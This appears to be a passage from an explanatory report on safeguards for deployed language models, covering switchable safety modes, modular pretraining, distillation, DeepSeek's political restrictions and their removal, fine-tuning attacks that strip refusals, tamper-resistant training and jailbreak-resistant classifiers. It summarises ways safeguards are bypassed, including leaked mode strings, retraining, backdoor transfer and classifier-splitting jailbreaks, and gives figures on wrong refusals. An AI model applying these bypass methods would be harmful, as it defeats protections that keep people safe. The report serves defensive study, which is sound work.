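Dearnaley's 2024 post *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* takes tagging much further, proposing to train a model entirely on synthetic text. Humans in this text behave realistically, sometimes badly, while AIs always act for the good of humanity. Tags mark everything the AIs say, do or think, and another pair of tags marks where an AI quotes a human.

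The serving software starts every answer inside the AI tags, blocks any out-of-order tag, and ends the answer if the model closes the AI section. The model can then predict how a selfish or violent person would act, which it needs to do to understand people, but it can't write as such a person except in a quotation.

No one has tested this, and Dearnaley admits that it might not work. The worst failure would be a model that slipped into human motives without producing the closing tag, because the software reacts only to tags. Dearnaley also worries about faulty moral arguments that always lean the same way. One suggested remedy is to have three models check one another. If each slips 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two slip together only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

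The data would also be expensive. Dearnaley estimates that a very advanced model would need about a quadrillion tokens. Writing and checking them would cost about $40 billion at 2024 prices, assuming about ten passes, a quarter of them writing at $7.50 per million tokens and the rest reading at $2.50, for an average of $3.75.

### Safety modes selected by a secret string

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing built a switch that needs only fine-tuning. They taught the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B three modes. One gives safe and constructive answers, one refuses, and one answers without any safety limits, which the company's own testers can use to produce attack material.

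To make the training data, the researchers had the model answer about 11,000 English prompts once in each mode, following a written safety policy. They paired each answer with the random eight-character string assigned to its mode, then fine-tuned the model on all the answers together, mixed with ordinary conversations. The deployer's server puts one of the strings in the system prompt, where users don't see it. For instance, if a classifier flags a request as risky, the server can use the string for the mode that refuses.

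The modes held to different degrees. These are averages over five English test sets, which contain mostly risky requests and some jailbreaks:

| Mode selected | Safe, constructive answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

The refusing mode's rate of unsafe answers in this test was zero to the precision reported, but it answered about one request in nine, including some harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In the constructive mode, nearly all the unsafe answers came from the jailbreak set, where the rate was 3%.

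Si and colleagues also tested what happens when the server omits the string or sends a wrong one. They scored each unsafe answer 0, each refusal 50 and each safe and useful answer 100. A version trained on both English and Chinese policies scored 97.5 in English with the right string, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random wrong string, compared with 78.3 for the original Qwen3-8B. On English jailbreaks, the wrong string lowered the score from 94.3 to 83.4. Such a bug would be easy to miss because the answers would still look normal.

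A string of eight random letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible combinations, so guessing one over a network is unrealistic. However, a careless employee could reveal the string, or the model could do so by repeating its system prompt to a user. A company can change a leaked password in a minute, but to replace a leaked string it has to fine-tune the model again. The experiments test wrong and missing strings, but not a user who has learned the right one.

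The tutoring company has no use for an unfiltered mode in a product for children and would do better to leave it out. But Si and colleagues trained the three modes together, so their results don't show how well the other two would work without it.

### Ranking the system prompt above the user

Most deployers steer a model with ordinary sentences in the system prompt. This works only if the model follows the system prompt when a user contradicts it, so developers train it on examples of such conflicts. In the tutor's case, the system prompt might say to give only hints, and the pupil might write that the teacher has changed the rule. The answer in the training example still gives only a hint. Other examples contain harmless requests that don't conflict with the system prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore users.

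The model distinguishes the deployer's instructions from the user's text by the markers that the chat template puts around each, so the deployer's software must prevent users from typing those markers. Even then, giving the deployer's instructions priority is only a learned tendency. Both texts reach the weights as one sequence of tokens, and Dearnaley points out that anyone who controls part of a prompt can push the model in another direction. By contrast, the software applies a ban on a token after the model has finished its calculation.

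Distillation can also move the system prompt's content into the weights, as Fu and colleagues did with safety instructions. Si and colleagues similarly reduced a long policy to an eight-character string. The drawback is that the company can no longer edit the instructions in minutes.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, found a middle way. They leave all of the model's weights alone and train a single new input token, which is a list of numbers that the model processes like a word. Their loss is

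L = KL( P(y | x, I) ‖ P(y | x, b) ),

where x is the user's prompt, y the answer, I the written instruction and b the new token. The same frozen model produces both sets of probabilities.

Radevski and colleagues found that a single steering token worked as well as the written instruction it replaced. They also trained an "and" token that joins two others, and it worked with behaviours it hadn't been trained on. But their 15 behaviours were all easy to check, such as answering in Spanish or in fewer than 50 words. None concerned safety, and no one in these tests tried to override the token.

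### Knowledge in removable modules

All of these switches change what a model does with its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights whichever setting the deployer picks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make the knowledge itself removable, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

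A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that holds much of what the model knows. GRAM leaves this core in place and adds several small modules beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 for on or 0 for off.

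The modules specialise because the training software controls which weights each batch of text can change:

1. For a batch on a sensitive subject, such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The software always updates the module, but it updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
2. For a batch of general text, it always updates the core. Some of the time (one batch in five), it also switches on a random module and updates that too, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
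3. After training, the deployer switches off or deletes the modules that a given user shouldn't have.

Updating the core more often on sensitive text makes the model better at everything, including the subjects the deployer later wants to remove. The distiller has to choose an update frequency that balances general ability against ability in those subjects.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They find the step at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, had the same prediction error as the model they are testing, and divide it by the total number of steps in the ordinary model's training run. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had that error at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Error falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone. If the error at step s were 10 × s^(−0.1), for example,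 it would be 4.19 at step 6,000 and 3.98 at step 10,000, a difference of about 5%.

They first tried the method on children's stories, using models with 26 million parameters and treating four story topics as sensitive. The last column below shows the ratio after an attacker fine-tunes the model on a small sample of the removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
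|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA additions | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models reach 0.78 on topics they never trained on, because most of what they learn from other stories carries over. GRAM comes very close to the filtered models with one training run, while filtering takes five.

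The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, and the general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of data and its own module of 49 million weights. GRAM again performed about the same as the filtered models on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed. So did LoRA additions, which were trained one subject at a time on top of a filtered model.

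GRAM did better than LoRA in two further tests. In the first, the model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, while combining four LoRA additions made every subject worse. One training run therefore gives 16 usable combinations of the four GRAM modules. The second test removed the subject labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and their ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's training software switched on every module for unlabelled text, and the researchers think most of the new virology knowledge went to the module that already specialised in it. However, they removed the labels at random, while a real classifier would tend to miss the same unusual documents every time.

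Removal also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while unlearning after training mostly failed. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this time keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects and recovered less of the gap under attack, though they still predicted text on those subjects better than smaller models did. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, except for a jump in the kept subject at 5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute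 to a change in their training procedure. They ran the two largest sizes only once.

The tutor's 3 billion parameters fall within this range. The company could put detailed knowledge of hazardous reactions in a module, switch it on for verified science teachers who are planning lessons, and delete it from the school copies. But the company would have to pretrain the tutor with GRAM, which Roland and colleagues didn't test on assistants. They measured how well their models predicted text, not how they answered questions, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or refusal training would weaken the separation between core and modules. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate, as school chemistry and explosives might. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models, and Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary.

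### Fixing a switch by distillation

Distillation can make one setting of a switch permanent in the student model. The serving software holds the teacher in one mode while the teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers without the tag, string or system prompt that selected the mode. The student learns that mode as its ordinary behaviour and gets no training signal for any other. If the software bans a tag, the student trains on the rescaled probabilities. In the code example, it would learn 0.80 and 0.20 at both lines and would not learn the 0.995.

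Si and colleagues ran the nearest test of this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the constructive answers alone. The resulting model scored 93.0 in English, compared with 97.6 for the English-only switchable model, and 77.3 on the HarmBench set of harmful requests, compared with 94.8. Training the modes together seems to have made the safe one stronger. A second round of training, which used answers from the other modes as examples of what to avoid, closed the overall gap. The constructive answers came from the original model, so a model trained on the finished switchable model's answers might do better.

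The student's starting weights also matter. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, its weights may still contain the unused mode, and a little fine-tuning could bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a French-speaking backdoor through lists of numbers, which suggests that a mode with a secret trigger could also transfer to a student with the same base model. Starting the student from fresh weights avoids most of this risk, as it does when a developer distils a model after unlearning.

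The deployer of the fixed student has no string to protect and can't select the wrong mode by mistake. The behaviour also works in the school copies, where the company runs no server. But the deployer can't tighten the model's answers when a classifier raises an alarm, loosen them for a teacher, or monitor the probability of a warning tag. Changing the policy requires more training. The company could reasonably run the switchable tutor on its website and give the schools the fixed one.

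### If the full weights leak

Someone who steals the weights gets everything trained into them, but not the company's software that set the switch.

| Switch | What the deployer was doing | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tags | Banning the bad tag | A model that can write either kind of text, with no ban |
| Warning tag | Discarding continuations likely to lead to it | A model that recognises unsafe text, with nothing acting on it |
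| Secret strings | Sending the string for one mode | All the modes; the strings may not be in the stolen files, but the thief can retrain the model |
| System-prompt ranking | Writing the system prompt | A model that ranks the thief's own system prompt first |
| Steering token | Adding the token to each request | The ordinary model, if the token was stored elsewhere |
| GRAM modules | Switching modules off | Every module in the stolen files, ready to switch on |
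| Mode fixed by distillation | Nothing | A model with one mode, which the thief can try to retrain |

If one of the modes selected by the secret strings was unfiltered, the leak is worse than it would be for an ordinary model, because the distiller has already done some of the work a thief would need to do to get unfiltered outputs.

Whether GRAM's safeguard sits in the model or at the interface depends on where the modules are. Roland and colleagues showed that gradually turning a module up from 0 to 1 restores the model's ability in that subject to the ordinary model's level, so switching a module off gives no protection once someone else has it. If the module has been deleted, a thief would have to teach the model the subject again. A host could therefore keep the sensitive modules on a few well-guarded servers for approved users and run only the core everywhere else. For the same reason,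 Roland and colleagues suggest that developers delete such modules before releasing a model's weights to the public.

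## When someone else runs or retrains the weights

Weights that a company publishes, like stolen weights, include the safeguards trained into the model but not those at the interface. Anyone who downloads the weights can then try to remove the remaining safeguards with further training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a useful case because its models avoid questions about Chinese politics that most other models answer. Researchers can therefore tell this restriction apart from ordinary safety training. They have looked for it in the app, the downloadable weights, a retrained version and several student models trained on DeepSeek outputs.

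### DeepSeek's restrictions in the app and in the weights

Chinese rules explain some of the filtering. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, AI companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register with the internet regulator before they launch a public service. The lists are secret but probably include the names of leaders and events such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

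DeepSeek does part of its filtering at the interface. Zhicheng Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that its official app runs filters on the server, separately from the restrictions in the weights. Such filters can be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about companies' annual reports. On DeepSeek's own service, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, on its developer's service, refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Refusals affected only 0.08% of attempts in the benchmark.

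The downloadable weights come without those filters but have restrictions of their own. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 restricted and three American models accepted. They then had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 restricted every question on 66 of the topics. In 97% of its restricted answers to the original prompts, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of refusing outright, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of them.

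A restriction in the weights can also take effect when another company hosts the model. Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek's general model, V3, on Microsoft's cloud, where it restricted 13% of the same prompts. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed markedly from other models' answers, while answers from the version hosted by AWS did not. Hosts can use different prompt formats and settings, which might explain the gap. A company that rents an open-weight model should test the version its host serves.

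Newer DeepSeek models are still restricted. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded claims critical of China.

A model with strict political limits can still have weak safeguards against harm. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government assessment from September 2025, tested several models with a common jailbreak. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

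### Retraining and distilling DeepSeek's models

The AI search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to remove the political restrictions, using 40,000 prompts covering about 300 restricted topics, and published the result as *R1 1776*. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on the new model and found no restricted answers.

But the retrained model's answers weren't always accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer nearly all of these prompts in full, and GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons.

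Distillation mostly removed the restrictions, though no one was trying to remove them. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 samples. These models restricted only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts, perhaps because few of the samples touched on Chinese politics.

Naseh and colleagues then tested how much political material it takes to pass the restriction on. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the student gave restricted answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Its scores on maths and science tests barely fell. The restriction also spread to Chinese political topics that weren't in the added examples.

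In July 2026, the company CTGT tested whether DeepSeek's restrictions would pass to a student model through unrelated data, in this case about finance. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted on Hacker News by CTGT's cgorlla, describes the study. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points. Every student's gap was within 1 point of the gap for the model it started from.

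According to a passage of the write-up that a reader quoted under the post, there was no China-sensitive material in the 220 training prompts, the 176 on-policy examples or the 181 answers kept for fine-tuning. The theory of subliminal learning also gave little reason to expect a transfer, because the teacher and student started from different weights, and cgorlla says the company expected this result. The test was also small, using a few hundred examples compared with the 10,000 or more in typical subliminal-learning experiments.

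Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers one pairing of models and didn't test general safety refusals. The word "undone" in its title is misleading, because the student never had a restriction for CTGT to remove. The result also doesn't show that unrelated data is always safe, since Konig and colleagues found that students picked up weakened refusals from harmless answers.

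The more immediate danger for the tutoring company is a small number of answers that openly show an unwanted restriction. If its teacher model came from DeepSeek, 30 reading exercises about Taiwan might do more damage than thousands of chemistry problems. The company can find those exercises with a keyword search.

### How easily retraining removes refusals

Safety refusals are as vulnerable to retraining as R1's political restrictions. In 2023, *Shadow Alignment*, by Xianjun Yang and colleagues, described how easily fine-tuning could subvert a model trained to be safe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that just dozens of harmful examples are sometimes enough. Even harmless data can weaken refusals. Maths exercises did so in the student models that Shang and colleagues trained, though the effect was smaller when the teacher model had been pretrained for safety.

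*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic recent study, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including some with added defences. It ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering method to find the settings that did the most damage. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a vague or useless answer scored low even if the model didn't refuse.

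A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Without this rule, the search can select models that comply with every request but have little knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search didn't account for ability.

All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. A few trials on larger models gave no sign that size helps. In a matched comparison, Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion. All of these models are older and smaller than the leading open-weight models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to the newer ones.

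### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers have often judged an open-weight release by how well the published model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will retrain the published one first. Most users don't need the skill to retrain a model themselves, since they can download "uncensored" versions that others have already published for many open models.

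The OpenAI researchers therefore tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could before its release in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. One version refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its abilities. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

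The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web browsing.

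The cybersecurity version hardly improved. The original gpt-oss had never refused in those tests, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the company asked about release:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability? In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even its own best training methods hadn't got the model that far.
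- Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology? On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

They acknowledge a weakness in the second question. If each new open-weight model is only 2 points more dangerous than the last, ten releases add 20 points, though no single release looks significant. They therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the increase.

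The worst case can also get worse after release, because the weights will remain available while training methods, data and tools improve. Wallace and colleagues concede that their own datasets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. That filtering roughly halved several biology-related datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without it. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

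### Training a model to withstand retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusals survive fine-tuning. One common approach rehearses the attack. The training software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, checks whether the copy still refuses, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will hold out better. A simplified version of the loss is

L = L_use(θ) + λ × L_harm(A(θ)),

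where θ is the model's weights and A(θ) is the weights after the rehearsed attack. L_use measures errors on ordinary work, L_harm measures harmful compliance, and λ sets how much the second matters.

Suppose version X of the tutor gets 20% of ordinary questions wrong and fulfils 90% of harmful requests after the attack, while version Y gets 25% wrong and fulfils 40%. With λ = 1, the losses are 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10 and 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, so training favours Y. With λ = 0.05, the losses are 0.245 and 0.27, so training favours X. By choosing λ, the distiller decides how much ability to give up for resistance to the attack.

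The rehearsal covers only the attacks the distiller thought of and was able to simulate. A real attacker might train for longer or on different data. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Their own tests of five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences were similarly discouraging. The best known, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so the model would be useless to a school as a tutor.

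Whether a defence seems to work can depend on the strength of the test. Many of these defences assume a weak attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a limited test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster for this test, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 on both models, to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. In the full-strength test, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences in this comparison.

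The weak test is still useful because it resembles what happens when a well-meaning customer's data contains a few bad examples, or when a host limits how much a customer can change. Someone with a downloaded copy has no such limits. These experiments tested only defences based on refusal, but models that never learned the dangerous material have resisted retraining for longer.

### Fine-tuning on the host's servers

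A host that keeps the weights has several chances to catch damage that fine-tuning does to the model's safeguards. For example, a tutoring company might let schools upload their own worksheets to fine-tune its AI tutor on the company's servers.

**The company can screen the examples before training.** It should reject the whole upload if it looks suspicious, as Microsoft does, rather than delete only the bad rows. If an upload contains 200 harmful examples and the screen catches 90% of them, deleting those rows leaves 20, which might still be enough to weaken the model's refusals. Data written to pass the screen can still get through, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with Claude.

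**The company can protect the tutor's refusals during training.** It can mix its own safety examples into each school's data, or add a term to the loss that penalises changes in how the tutor responds to harmful requests. It can also limit the number of training steps and how far each step moves the weights, which keeps customers' fine-tuning closer to the weak test than to the strong one.

**After training, the company can test and repair the model.** It should ask each school's version the same harmful and harmless questions that it asked the original tutor. If the refusals have weakened, the company can retrain the model to refuse, edit the affected weights or withhold the model. With 200 schools and 2,000 test questions each, it would have 400,000 answers to check, so it would have to automate most of the work.

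A well-meaning school needs this test too, because Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data still made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. But they searched for the most damaging settings, so an ordinary customer's fine-tuning would probably do less harm.

A company that serves a customer's retrained model can keep its own classifiers running. Suppose a school's retrained version fulfils 20% of harmful requests, and the company's classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 2% of harmful requests succeed. The share could be higher in practice, because an odd or ambiguous question may get past both the model and the classifier. On a laptop without a classifier, the same weights would fulfil the full 20%.

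Hossain and colleagues point out that protections that work during or after fine-tuning depend on control of the training process. A host can require them, but an attacker with a downloaded copy would leave them out, so the publisher of an open-weight model has to build in any resistance before release.

### What a publisher of weights can still offer

The tutoring company can't force a school to keep a safeguard, but it can make the safe setup the easiest to use. It could package the weights with a small classifier and a recommended system prompt, and have its installer turn both on. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who build on someone else's model may also find classifiers and user monitoring useful.

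This protects a school from its pupils much better than it protects the company from the school, because a pupil who controls only the message can't remove the classifier, but a technician with access to the laptop can. Even a responsible school has a reason to turn the classifier off, since it takes up memory and time on a machine that already has to run a 1.5-gigabyte tutor.

The company could also use a licence, as Thinking Machines does with Inkling, and require schools to keep the classifier. A school or a large cloud company is easy to identify and has a reputation to protect, so it has good reason to comply. Someone who anonymously posts a retrained copy has much less to fear, and the people who download that copy may never see the licence.

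| What the publisher offers | Whom it helps | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anyone who runs the weights unchanged | Anyone who can fine-tune, or who finds a retrained copy |
| Knowledge left out of pretraining | Anyone who runs the weights, and the public | Someone with suitable data and computing, or who supplies the missing text in the prompt |
| Tamper-resistant training | Deployers who fine-tune lightly | Someone willing to train longer or try other settings |
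| Classifier in the download | Deployers who want protection from their users | Any deployer, but not a user who only sends messages |
| Recommended system prompt | Deployers without safety staff | Any deployer |
| Licence | A publisher that can identify the deployer | Anonymous users, and anyone the publisher can't take to court |
| Corrected weights | Deployers who install updates | Anyone who keeps the old file |

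If a model is too big for most people's computers, its publisher can also ask the few companies able to host it to run the classifier as a condition of getting a support contract or an early copy. A user could still look for a host that had refused, but most people would find the protected service first. The tutor runs on a laptop, so the company has to persuade each school separately to run the classifier.

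## Filtering requests and answers with classifiers

The tutoring company can run a classifier on its own website, though it can't make a school run one. The classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the website's software acts when the score exceeds a threshold. The company has to decide which text to give the classifier, where to set the threshold, and what to do when a request's score exceeds it.

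### What each kind of classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. If it blocks the request, the company doesn't pay to generate an answer. But an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out, so some companies screen answers too.

If an output classifier checks only complete answers, the user has to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it. A streaming classifier avoids most of this delay by updating its score as the model writes, and the software can stop the answer partway through.

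An exchange classifier evaluates the request and the answer together. Without the request, an answer such as "Twice that amount should be enough" could be advice about salt in a soup or about a poison.

These three types need only text, so a business that rents a model, such as the pharmacy, can run them as easily as the host can. A probe reads the main model's internal activity, so only a party that runs the weights can use one. The tutoring company runs the weights on its website, so it can use all four types.

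| Type | What it reads | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | Host or business customer | Harmful answers to innocent-looking requests |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | Host or business customer | Answers that look harmless without the question |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | Host or business customer | Cost, if a large classifier has to follow every answer |
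| Probe | The main model's internal activity | Whoever runs the weights | Usually needs retraining for each new version of the model |

### Training a classifier from written rules

A company that wants to block a particular harm may have few real examples of it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generated examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. Their sample rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. They list allowed subjects to limit wrong refusals.

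The Anthropic researchers turned the rules into two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known styles of jailbreak.
3. A language model writes further attacks.
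4. The researchers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

To cover a new threat, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

The output classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its loss is

L = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₜ when the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) when it isn't. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps stabilise the training, and λ sets its weight.

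If the estimates after each of three tokens of a harmful answer are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the penalties are 2.30, 0.92 and 0.11. Most of the loss comes from the first token, so training pushes the classifier to recognise harm early. That can be a problem when a harmful answer opens with the same words as a harmless one.

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

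Because of a mistake, the serving software could send participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This caused one report that had looked like a universal jailbreak. A deployer therefore needs to test both the classifier and the software that acts on its score.

The second test was automated and used classifiers that needed less compute and were trained on the chemical-weapons rules. They cut the jailbreak success rate, the share of attempts the model did not refuse, from 86% to below 5%. Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

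No single system achieved all of these results. The prototype that withstood human attackers refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so its 3,000 hours of testing don't show how well the classifiers that use less compute would resist the same attackers.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even when a classifier adds only an extra 0.38% of refusals, wrong refusals can far outnumber correct ones, as they can with the tutor's trained refusals. If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. If it also catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones, fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

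By the formula for choosing when to refuse, blocking is still worthwhile here if answering a harmful request is more than about 111 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would say this is true of nerve agents, but probably not of swearing.

Many test scores are also misleading because harmful requests are rare. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA to compare classifiers on 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from a set of real chatbot requests in which roughly 7% were toxic. On a test with 7% harmful prompts, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would be correct in about 87% of its flags. On the million requests above, the same classifier would catch 9 harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct.

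Artificial Analysis's main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test. Recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) and specificity (the share of harmless prompts allowed) don't depend on this, so they are more useful to a deployer. Artificial Analysis reports both. Its comparison covers only prompts, so the tutoring company would have to test the classifiers on answers itself.

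### Reading the question and answer together

Anthropic later looked for weaknesses in its own design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which neither classifier received enough of the conversation to detect the harm. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker who needs expert help would lose much of it, but the 49% result shows that a future attack might weaken the model much less.

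The first remedy was to replace both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the request as context. This used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger classifier now processed every answer.

People then attacked the old and new designs, trying to get eight questions about weapons answered. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate fell by about half. This is weak evidence that the new design is stronger, because the counts are so small. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

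### Two stages instead of one

Most requests are so plainly harmless that a careful check is a waste of money. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only the suspicious cases to a costly one. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit, the costly one costs 20, and 5% of requests go on to the second stage. The average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units,

a tenth of what it would cost to run the second classifier on every request.

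The first stage can often flag harmless requests, since a false alarm only triggers another check. But it must rarely miss harmful requests, because the second stage doesn't check anything the first stage hasn't flagged. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

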